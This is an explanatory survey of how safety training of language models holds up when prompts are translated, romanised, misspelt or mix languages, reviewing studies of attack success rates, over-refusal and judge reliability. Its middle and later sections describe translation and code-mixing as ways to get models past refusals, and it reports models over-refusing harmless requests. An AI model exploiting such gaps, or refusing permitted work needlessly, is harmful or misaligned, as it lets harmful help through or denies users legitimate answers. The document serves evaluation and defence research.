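# Safety alignment for multilingual and multimodal models when prompts are misspelt or mix languages

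## What safety training covers and how people write

Safety alignment trains an AI model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It applies to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A model first learns language from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests.

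Most of the training examples that teach models to refuse are correctly spelt sentences in one language, usually English. But users often write differently. Someone in Delhi may type Hindi in Latin letters, mix in English nouns, leave out vowels and make typos. Others speak their requests or attach photographs. Researchers have begun to ask whether models still recognise harmful requests in these forms and still help with harmless ones.

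### How developers train a model to refuse

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) define safety alignment as training that follows pretraining and aims to reduce harmful outputs, chiefly supervised fine-tuning on safety examples and preference optimisation. Their definition excludes measures such as filtering harmful text from the pretraining data.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts, write or generate the response they want for each, and adjust the model's parameters to make that response more probable. The desired response is a refusal for a harmful prompt and a useful answer for a harmless one. The harmless examples matter because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse harmless prompts too.

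SFT shows the model only good responses, and preference training adds worse ones for comparison. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, doesn't use a reward model. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes DPO as working directly on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". In safety data, the chosen response to a harmful prompt is typically a refusal and the rejected one complies.

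The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and then minimises this quantity over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, given the prompt, and p_ref is the probability from the frozen copy. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the refusal then becomes twice as probable and the harmful answer half as probable, the loss drops to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. Training continues in that direction over thousands of pairs.

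Every term in the formula comes from a prompt in the dataset, so the formula does not reward the model for refusing one of those prompts when two letters are swapped or half the words are in Hindi. If the model also refuses those versions, it does so because it happens to represent them much as it represents the original.

Safety training has a large effect where it applies. Krasnodębska and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a version whose refusal mechanism other developers had disabled. On their English test prompts, the ordinary model gave unsafe answers 3.3% of the time and the altered one 81.1%. So the ordinary model can still produce harmful answers but has learned to refuse, and a given prompt may or may not trigger that refusal.

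### Where the examples come from

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 open text datasets for testing or improving safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, five cover one other language each, and 16 combine English with at least one other language. The dataset with the most languages covers 106, using test cases machine-translated from English. Companies also hold private data, which may differ, but outside researchers mostly work with the datasets in this catalogue.

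The way researchers make these datasets also favours tidy text. About half were written by hand, mostly by the researchers themselves, who spell carefully. Another 26 fill words into fixed templates, and about a fifth of all datasets released since 2023 consist entirely of model-generated text. Röttger and colleagues found very few datasets with natural conversations between users and models. Reuse spreads the same style, since 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their prompts from older ones.

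Adding languages to safety data does not by itself add nonstandard spellings or scripts. *MPO* (2025) started from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of English preference pairs on safety questions, and used Google Translate versions of 100 of them to evaluate other languages. Translation software produces standard spelling in the standard script. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets and repeatedly traced supposedly native-authored material back to machine-translated English. It found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili.

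Quality filters can also keep mixed-language text out of safety training data. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, which has over 4,000 preference pairs in each of 12 European languages. They had models generate harmful questions and kept those that two safety classifiers both flagged. They also used a language-identification program to discard questions that weren't in the expected language. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it probably also removes a good deal of text that mixes languages.

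### How people type

People who speak more than one language often mix them. Mazumder and Anil (2026), in *A Two-Way Street*, define code-mixing as the use of two or more languages within one sentence or conversation, treat "code-switching" as a synonym, and describe the practice as frequent on social media, in messaging and in everyday talk. *Cracking code-mixing*, an older Microsoft article, puts it at about 3.5% of all tweets. The share is far higher among Indian users, though published figures range from roughly a third to a little over half. Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*, cite research in which the proportion of Indian Twitter users who prefer Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. India Education Diary's *Hinglish Helps Users Engage More Effectively with a Broader Audience*, a press account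 of what appears to be the same research, gives just over 34%, based on 260,000 posts by 17,000 users.

People also switch languages when they talk to chatbots. In a small experiment in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), with groups of 24 and 18 people, 28% to 67% of participants switched at least once in a conversation, depending on the chatbot and the topic.

Romanisation means writing a language in Latin letters when it has another script. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) give the examples "Aap kaise hain", Hindi for "how are you?", and "meeru ela unnaru" in Telugu. They stress that such sentences keep the vocabulary and grammar of the native language. Romanisation may be the normal way to type Hindi. Gharami and colleagues cite a 2014 study of social media in which 93% of posts by native Hindi speakers were in Latin letters and under 3% in Devanagari, the standard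 script.

The best recent counts come from a health service. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, drew a sample of 3,153 messages that mothers, pregnant women and caregivers had sent to an Indian maternal-health organisation over WhatsApp. Their counts give these shares:

| Language | Messages in the sample | In Latin letters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 860 | 702 | 82% |
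| Telugu | 523 | 383 | 73% |
| Punjabi | 356 | 227 | 64% |
| Kannada | 463 | 210 | 45% |
| Nepali | 212 | 87 | 41% |
| Marathi | 418 | 165 | 39% |

These people were asking about pregnancies and newborn babies, so people write this way about serious matters as well as in jokes on social media. One person wrote "8 month kya kuch krna chaiye ky ni krna chaiye", asking what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month. The message combines an English noun, romanised Hindi and missing vowels ("krna" for "karna").

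Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, uses digits for sounds those letters do not cover, such as 3 and 7 for two throat consonants. It has no standard spelling. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) list 7abibi, 7bbi, 7abebe and 7bibi as possible forms of the word for "my love", and mention earlier work that found 69 spellings of the phrase "God willing" in Algerian comments. One spelling can also stand for different words, as "matar" does for "airport" and "rain".

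Between June and August 2025, Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers. In the five countries with enough responses, more people said their use of Arabizi had fallen since they started texting than said it had risen. Ten respondents in Egypt had stopped using it altogether, compared with one or none in each of Algeria, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia. Those who still use it mostly cited convenience, because typing is faster and they do not have to change keyboards when switching to French or English. The survey circulated through social media and research mailing lists, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of any population uses Arabizi. It does show that some people still use Arabizi even though phones can now display Arabic.

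Non-standard spelling also occurs within the Latin alphabet. A phonetic spelling, such as "dezain" for "design", keeps the sound of the word, and a writer may use it deliberately and consistently. A typo, such as a swapped, missing or neighbouring letter, is accidental and depends more on the layout of the keys than on the sound of the word. Training data made from a list of phonetic spellings will therefore contain few of the forms that typos produce.

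### What a tokeniser does with a misspelt word

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into units called tokens and replaces each with a number. The model then looks up a learned vector for each number. Many tokenisers build their list of tokens by starting with single characters and finding the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. They merge that pair into a new token, then repeat the process many thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens.

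A toy tokeniser with seven merges is enough to see the consequence. Suppose that it has learned, in this order: d+e, s+i, g+n, a+i, ai+n, si+gn, de+sign. (A real tokeniser has a far longer list and may cut these words elsewhere.)

| Input | What the merges do | Resulting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| design | de, si and gn form; si and gn join; de and sign join | design |
| dezain | de forms; ai forms and takes up the n; no merge includes z | de · z · ain |
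| desgin | de forms; no other pair is on the list | de · s · g · i · n |

A human reader recognizes the three spellings as nearly the same word. The model receives one token for the first, three for the second and five for the third, and neither misspelling contains the token for "design". The model has to infer the meaning of "dezain" from its fragments, based on how they appeared in similar contexts during training.

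Models can often understand misspelt or mixed-language prompts because pretraining text is full of misspellings, Hinglish and Arabizi, but their comprehension still suffers. Khullar and colleagues took 453 health prompts, had GPT-4o write each one in native script and in Latin letters, and asked five models to judge how urgent it was. Scores on a standard accuracy measure averaged 5.4 points lower for the romanised versions. The medical content was identical, so the loss must come from how the prompts were written.

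A model may understand a harmful prompt well enough to answer it but not recognise that it should refuse. In 2023 Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that this happens because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, which they called "mismatched generalisation". Early tests with translated prompts fitted this explanation. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) recounts a 79% success rate for such prompts against GPT-4 in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training), and Onuoha and colleagues report that another model of that period gave about 83% unsafe responses in Swahili. Onuoha and colleagues add that by 2026 developers had largely fixed this problem for single translated prompts, though conversations over several turns still drew harmful responses.

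### Measuring refusal

Studies usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. With thousands of responses to label, they normally use a judge model, a language model that labels another model's output. Krasnodębska and colleagues used two safety classifiers and a third model, GPT-4o-mini, to resolve disagreements. Other teams use different judges and different criteria for what counts as unsafe, so an ASR of 10% in one study and 15% in another does not necessarily mean that the first model is safer.

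ASR also has a trivial optimum. A model that refuses everything scores zero. The corresponding error on the other side is over-refusal, declining a harmless request, and its rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. Take three invented models, each tested on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
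| A | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 6% | 5% |
| C | 4 | 90 | 2% | 45% |

By ASR alone, A is the best of the three and B the worst, though most people would want B. The harmless prompts must also be ones a model might wrongly refuse, since almost any model will answer a question about the weather. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used test sets for over-refusal, consist of requests that sound dangerous but are not.

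Even the two rates together can mislead when the input is unusual. A model that replied to every prompt with nonsense would score zero on both. When Sharma and colleagues asked four models to write romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, one of them, Qwen3.5-35B, got stuck repeating the same word or phrase on 13 occasions. A judge that checks only whether an output is harmful would count such a reply as safe. Automatic judges may also have trouble with romanised text itself. When Sharma and colleagues compared a language model's quality scores with those of native speakers, the two differed by about 4 points on a 12-point scale. This is only a warning, though a fairly strong one, about automatic judging of romanised text, because the study had one human rater per language and scored quality, not safety.

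Yoon and colleagues also found that aligned models can be less helpful even when they don't refuse. They compared four aligned models with versions stripped of their refusal mechanism, using harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in six languages, and had a judge model pick the more helpful response. The "safety cost" in a language, which is the proportion of comparisons that the stripped version wins, was generally higher outside English. On XSTest and the standard OR-Bench, the aligned models hardly refused more often than the stripped ones but still lost on helpfulness, mainly because their answers were less complete and less usable. A user writing in Korean or Arabic may therefore get a less helpful answer even without a refusal.

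### Why more data cannot cover every case

Adding the missing kinds of text to the training data is the obvious remedy, and the number of examples required multiplies with each kind of variation covered. For example, 40 languages, two scripts (native and Latin), three degrees of mixing with English, three rates of spelling error, and three input types (text, text with an image, speech) make 40 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,160 conditions. At 500 examples per condition, the dataset would contain 1.08 million examples.

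These numbers are illustrative, and some of the combinations don't exist, because English has no second script and speech has no spelling. In other respects the count is low, because it assumes that each language mixes only with English, whereas 40 languages form 780 possible pairs. If any two of them may mix and the other choices stay the same, the total rises to 28,800 conditions and 14.4 million examples. Even a single condition, such as "Algerian Arabic in Latin letters", contains phrases with dozens of spellings, and 500 examples will cover very few of them.

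Templates can produce prompts in dozens of languages at once, but checking them is slower. At one minute per example, 1.08 million examples take 18,000 hours, and the work needs readers who are fluent in each language and used to seeing it misspelt. This check is necessary even if the same procedure has worked for another language. Onuoha and colleagues describe a pipeline that translated and checked Hausa and Swahili text in the same way; the Swahili text comfortably passed the pipeline's quality threshold, but a portion of the Hausa text fell below it.

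Even when safety data exists in a language, training on it may not make a model safer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that training a model on translated versions of a well-known English safety dataset reduced harmful responses when the translations were in high-resource languages, but brought little or no improvement when they were in low-resource ones. The finding may be out of date, since models have become much better at many languages, but it suggests that safety examples help only where the model already has a reasonable grasp of the language.

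The remaining option is to train on some conditions and rely on the effect spreading to others, which it does to some extent. *All Languages Matter* (2023) noted some evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages, though too little to make separate work on them unnecessary. In 2025, researchers who had tested Hindi-English prompts spelt by sound called for alignment that generalises across languages and kinds of input.

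A testable definition of generalisable safety alignment has to cover both kinds of error: the model must still refuse harmful requests in conditions that were absent from training, and it must not refuse more harmless requests there or anywhere else. Testing this means leaving some languages, spellings or input types out of the training data entirely, then measuring how the model responds to harmful and harmless prompts that use them. Refusing harmful requests in romanised Hindi is an easier test for a model that has seen romanised Hindi in training.

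## Widely used assistants tested across languages

The simplest way to test whether refusal carries over to another language is to translate a harmful English prompt and send it to the same model. The translation stays in one language and has standard spelling, so if the model now complies, the change of language is probably the reason. Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), did this with Google Translate in 12 languages. The 79% success rate against GPT-4 mentioned earlier comes from this test, and it counts a prompt as a success if any of several low-resource translations worked. Zulu, the single language with the highest success rate, reached 53%, while the rate in English was under 1%.

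Later models resist translated harmful prompts much better. Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that single prompts translated into four African languages were ineffective against ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on 75 harmful prompts. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, a test of 75 prompts would very rarely produce no unsafe responses, so the gap is probably real. It is far smaller than the gap from 2023.

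Two much larger studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much of the safety gap between English and other languages remains. One found that over a third of the model configurations it tested were least safe in English. The other found that 22% to 44% of the prompts handled safely in English, depending on the model, got an unsafe answer when translated.

### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

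*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 commercial models from five families on all 3,150 prompts in MultiJail, a published set of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine other languages. Three of those languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, count as low-resource. Most of the models were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results are weak evidence about the companies' strongest models.

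The researchers ran most models at four settings of temperature and a related parameter, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word. This gave 61 configurations (combinations of model and settings), and they collected ten responses per prompt from each, 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 scored each response from 5 (a clear refusal) down to 1 (full, usable help), and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe. Two of them re-scored 300 responses, using Google Translate for most languages, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether a response was safe 93% and 97% of the time.

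| Family | Configurations | Unsafe responses, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

The last column adds up to 22, but this overstates the pattern because it counts a model separately at each of four temperatures, even though it behaves much the same at all of them. Of the 16 underlying models, six did worst in English, and four of those are versions of Grok. The effect in Grok is large, though. Its non-reasoning versions, which answer without first working through intermediate steps, gave unsafe responses 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions were also less safe in English, with rates of 10.0% and 6.8%. GPT models fitted the older expectation better and often did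 worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Confused replies that the judge counts as safe seem to explain only a small part of why Grok looks safer in Bengali and other low-resource languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to find Grok replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged about 4% of replies in Javanese and under 2% in Swahili and Bengali. Excluding those replies raises Grok's unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% for English. They also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses from configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

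These checks don't rule out over-refusal. The study had no separate set of harmless prompts, so Grok may simply refuse more prompts of every kind in Bengali. MultiJail also includes some harmless prompts, and refusing them counts as safe. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of its 315 prompts as harmless or mostly so, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card.

On a second dataset, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. Compared with MultiJail, eight GPT configurations joined this group and eight Grok configurations left it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take the repeated result as evidence that it is not specific to MultiJail. But since the group changed between datasets, results from one dataset are not enough to conclude that a particular model family is weaker in English.

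### Four reasons for an unsafe answer

A failure rate does not show why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the reasons with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Here the configuration is the pupil, the prompt is the question, and a safe response is the correct answer. Four quantities do most of the work:

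- θ, the general safety of the model
- β, the difficulty of the prompt, estimated from English
- γ, the difficulty that a language adds to all prompts
- τ, the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language

The probability of a safe response is then

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

where σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula has two further terms. δ allows a given model to be stronger or weaker in a given language, and α describes how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

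In an invented example, a model has θ = 1.5 and a prompt has β = −1, with α set to 1 and δ to 0. In English, where γ and τ are zero by definition, the sum is 2.5 and the model responds safely 92% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.3, this drops only to 90%. If the prompt also has a τ of 2 in that language, it drops to 55%. A high γ means the model needs more safety training in the language, whereas a high τ means that one prompt needs checking.

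The method can separate these causes because they leave different patterns in the data. When all models do worse on nearly all prompts in Swahili, the estimate of γ goes up. When all models do worse on a single prompt in Swahili, that prompt's τ goes up, and when only one model does worse across prompts, its δ changes. The patterns leave some ambiguity, because adding 0.5 to γ and subtracting 0.5 from every τ would give identical predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, held their τ close to zero, and assumed that most other gaps are small. In simulations that imitated the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors did vary by language, depending on how common prompts that varied by language were.

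The estimates also show problems in low-resource languages. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder than in English after adjusting for the language's overall effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Gaps tended to be larger for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for discrimination. Individual models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next.

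The language of a prompt alone barely predicts whether the response will be safe. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability of ranking a random safe response above a random unsafe one, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from language alone scored 0.53, while their full predictive model scored 0.94. When they withheld all the results for one language and predicted them from the other nine, the full model still scored 0.875, and leaving out τ made no difference. A model's general safety and a prompt's difficulty in other languages evidently explain much of whether the response is safe in a new language.

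### Failures among prompts handled safely in English

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone measured what share of the prompts that a model answered safely in English got an unsafe answer in translation. Mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

A conditional rate can be high without any difference between languages. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of prompts in every language, and that a failure in one language is unrelated to a failure in another. For 1,000 prompts, the expected results are:

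| | Safe in Swahili | Unsafe in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 prompts that the model answers safely in English, it answers 90 unsafely in Swahili, a conditional failure rate of 10%. But it gives 100 unsafe answers in each language, so the unconditional failure rates are equal. Starting instead from the 900 prompts it answers safely in Swahili would give a 10% failure rate for English.

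The unconditional difference subtracts the prompts that become safe in translation (the lower-left 90) from those that become unsafe (the upper-right 90). The conditional rate uses only the upper row, so it can never be negative and can't show that a model is safer outside English. Grok answered 22.0% of prompts unsafely in English and 12.3% in Bengali, or 220 and 123 per 1,000. Even if only 30 of those 123 came from prompts answered safely in English, the conditional failure rate would be 30 out of 780, or 3.8%, and Bengali would appear to weaken the model's safeguards.

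Migone measures whether someone who has been refused in English might succeed with a translation, which is a sensible thing to test. In the 10% example they might, but they would be just as likely to succeed by sending the English prompt again. A good control would be to send every English prompt twice and subtract the share of safe answers that become unsafe the second time. Such random changes are common. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the answers to 18% to 28% of prompts switched between safe and unsafe when the temperature or random seed changed.

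Chance is unlikely to explain all of Migone's result. *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual data and testing, appears to describe an earlier version of the same study, with ten models, the same number of languages and over 210,000 responses. It reports the unconditional change in the rate of unsafe responses between English and low-resource languages. The rate was 20 to 25 percentage points higher in low-resource languages for the most affected models, about 15 points higher for a second group and 6 to 9 points higher for a third. The difference was less than 6 points for the last group because its models had high unsafe rates in every language.

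So for some models the gap is large by either measure. A conditional rate would misrepresent the models in the last group. A model that gives unsafe answers to 40% of prompts independently in each language would have a conditional rate of 40%, close to the top of Migone's range, despite having no language gap. The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. Migone estimated the same quantity from the same responses with three conditioning schemes, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes.

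The two studies also used different models, prompts and numbers of languages. Zhang and colleagues tested three low-resource languages, each with tens of millions of speakers, against 78 in Migone's study. Other evidence mostly supports a safety gap between English and other languages, though its size varies. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), several open models gave unsafe answers to translated prompts 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to English ones. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint testing exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards outside English tended to lag only slightly, with the weakest results for jailbreaks. The English reversals are good evidence that fewer training resources don't always mean less safety, but they do little to show that low-resource languages are safe.

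### Mistranslated prompts

A bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the translation removes the harmful part of a request, the model may answer the harmless question that remains. The judge may then record a safe response, even though the model never received the harmful request and had nothing to refuse. Or the judge may recognise the intended request and mark the harmless answer as unsafe.

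MultiJail's translations are supposed to be by native speakers. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to check 945 of them, and they found noticeable problems in 106 (11%), including 40 that were poor or unintelligible. In one Bengali prompt, slang for stealing a car had become an expression for warming it up, and in another, the word for illegal drugs had become the word for medicine. Six of the 50 largest values of τ belonged to severely mistranslated prompts, compared with about two expected by chance.

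Across the whole dataset, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Mistranslation seems to explain a few extreme outliers but not the general pattern. Even a perfectly translated prompt may not mean quite the same thing in another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with excellent translations and very large gaps, and found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some contained American references, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, that mean less to a reader in Bangladesh.

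The problem is probably worse in Migone's study, which covers many languages that translation software handles badly. Welo Data used commercial machine translation, with human review and spot checks, and found that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher for the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families of African languages than for low-resource Indo-European ones. Migone reports that the ten models largely agree on which families are riskier, but that this ranking is confounded with "translation degeneracy", or breakdowns in the translated text. The models' safeguards may be weaker in those languages, or the translations may just be worse. The differences between models are more reliable, because all ten received the same translations and the differences remained under every control that Migone applied.

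Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by checking the translations before they count the failures. Doing this in 78 languages takes a lot of work, but if they skip it, a high failure rate in a Nilo-Saharan language, for example, is hard to interpret.

### The same questions in English and Persian

A chatbot that answers a loaded question can mislead the user by accepting a false premise, even if it gives no dangerous instructions, so refusal is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. In *Lost in Translation*, published in July 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, looked for differences across languages in how chatbots answer such questions.

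In March 2026, researchers put eight questions about the Iran war and antisemitism to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 in both English and Persian, and compared the answers by close reading. All four models identified and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian. One question used a term that translates as "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope and declined the request at least once, but its Persian answers mostly discussed the strategy and interests of states.

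ADL distinguishes this kind of gap from a gap in knowledge. The Persian equivalent of "Jewlike" is a common derogatory adjective, and the Persian text that models learn from probably contains fewer explicit objections to it. This may explain the softer answers, but not why some Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical when the English ones gave its date and casualties, or why ChatGPT supplied nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. In these cases, the model had the relevant information but used it only in English.

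The study gives examples but no failure rates, so its size is of limited help. The size is also unclear, because ADL reports 800 responses, but asking four models eight questions ten times each in two languages would produce 640. The researchers read the Persian answers in a machine translation by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a native speaker reviewed a random sample of only 20. The translation may account for some of the softness in the Persian answers, but it cannot account for the missing links and outdated accounts of the war, which are the more convincing part of the report.

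### Developers' tests and moderation filters

Developers have their own reasons to test beyond English, especially for the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that a model output that poses little risk in one setting may be dangerous in another. It acknowledges that more research is needed on how models' cultural weaknesses affect chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A commercial assistant usually combines a language model with separate filters, so an unsafe answer in Thai or Swahili may not show which of them failed. Developers need to find out, because training the model further to refuse will not repair a filter.

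Tests that translate whole prompts, including those by Zhang and colleagues and by Migone, do not cover prompts that mix languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) varied the language of separate parts of a prompt, using English with Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the harmful prompts in all nine arrangements, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. A lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean an attack succeeded, according to the paper, because a model may fail to refuse and still give no harmful help. The parts were complete, correctly spelt pieces of text, quite different from a Hindi sentence written in Latin letters with English nouns in it.

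The filters are often language models too, trained to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard 119, and that the multilingual training data for such filters relies heavily on machine translation from English. Like translated refusal data, this translated training data adds languages but few romanised words, typing errors or sentences that mix languages, so a filter may cover 119 languages and still misread what people type in them.

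Translated data may also miss harms that depend on local context. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a test in 28 languages in which language models used as evaluators struggled with subtle content, such as bias and microaggressions. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which the accuracy of English-centred filters fell sharply on prompts fully adapted to African languages and settings. Its own 9.3% figure came from machine-translated prompts, so it may be too low.

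## Correctly spelt prompts that mix two languages

Mixing languages in a prompt can weaken refusal even when every word is spelt correctly. In 2024, Haneul Yoo and colleagues combined up to ten languages in one prompt and got 46.7% more successful attacks than in English. Later tests used two languages, which is closer to ordinary writing, and their results range from a collapse of refusal to almost no change.

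### Ten languages mixed with English

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) report the collapse in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They tested three small open models on loaded questions about culture and society, many of which prompt the model to endorse a prejudice. A generic set of 814 questions covered harms that most cultures recognise. A local set had about 30 questions for each of ten cultures, on matters such as caste in Hindi-speaking regions.

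Each culture had its own language: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. That language supplied the grammar and about 60% of each mixed prompt, and English supplied the other 40%. GPT-4o then labelled every response as harmful or harmless. The average attack success rates were:

| Model | Generic, English | Generic, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
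|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| mistral-7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages for the generic questions, with phi-4B going from 9.46% to 69.08% and the rates for mistral-7B and llama-3.1-8B rising by about 56 and 23 points. Every English rate for the generic set is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests 74 questions per culture, but most of the mixed-language rates are not. The two columns may therefore come from different numbers of responses.

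Chance is still a poor explanation for rises this large. If answers were just varying from one attempt to the next, prompts would often get a harmful answer in English and a harmless one in the mixed version. Banerjee and colleagues found so few of these cases that they left them out of their analysis.

The paper's figures don't show much of a link between a language's distance from English and the size of the change, although the paper suggests that some of the largest changes occur in distant languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Japanese. For phi-4B, the largest rise was in German, from 8% to 84%, and the smallest was in Chinese. For llama-3.1-8B, the largest rises were in Russian and German, and the rise in Arabic was only ten points.

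### What changed besides the mixing

Banerjee and colleagues do not report checking whether the mixed prompts kept their meaning, and in their main worked example the English and mixed prompts seem to be different questions. The influential words in the English question include "waste", but the mixed question is about people defacing historical sites and does not mention waste.

The Hindi and Bengali examples are also in Latin letters. If the rest of the data is like these examples, the prompts for those languages changed language, script and degree of mixing at once. The study has no fully translated prompts for comparison, so it can't show how much of the rise comes from mixing languages and how much from using a language other than English.

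In this study, GPT-4o judged a response harmful if it violated norms of cultural respect, safety or neutrality. Repeating a slur about immigrants would count, which is a real failure but a different one from helping with a crime. The harmful responses were usually not usable instructions, and some answers were partly nonsense. One response that counted as harmful explained "vandalizing" with a Hindi phrase that means "developing".

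Native speakers checked a sample of responses and disagreed with GPT-4o's judgments on 16.7% of those to Hindi prompts and 20.0% of those to Bengali prompts. Even if every disagreement were a false alarm by GPT-4o, correcting them would remove only about a third of phi-4B's average rise. The other eight languages had no such check.

### Which words drive the response

To find out why the models failed, Banerjee and colleagues used attribution, which estimates how much each word of a prompt influences the output. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input and changes it into the real prompt in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the output responds to each word, and then it adds up the results. They ranked the words by influence and computed, for each word,

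drift = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt)

A word that falls from first to fourth place has a drift of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. One that falls from tenth to thirteenth has a drift of only 0.02, so the measure mostly reflects changes among the most influential words.

Insulting or threatening words tended to lose influence when a model answered safely in English but harmfully in the mixed-language version. They kept their influence when both answers were harmful, and it changed little when both were harmless. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages prevents the model from detecting the words that would normally trigger a refusal. But they present this evidence mainly as word clouds and single examples. A romanised Hindi word also usually takes more tokens than its English equivalent, so part of the apparent loss could come from dividing one word's influence among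 several tokens.

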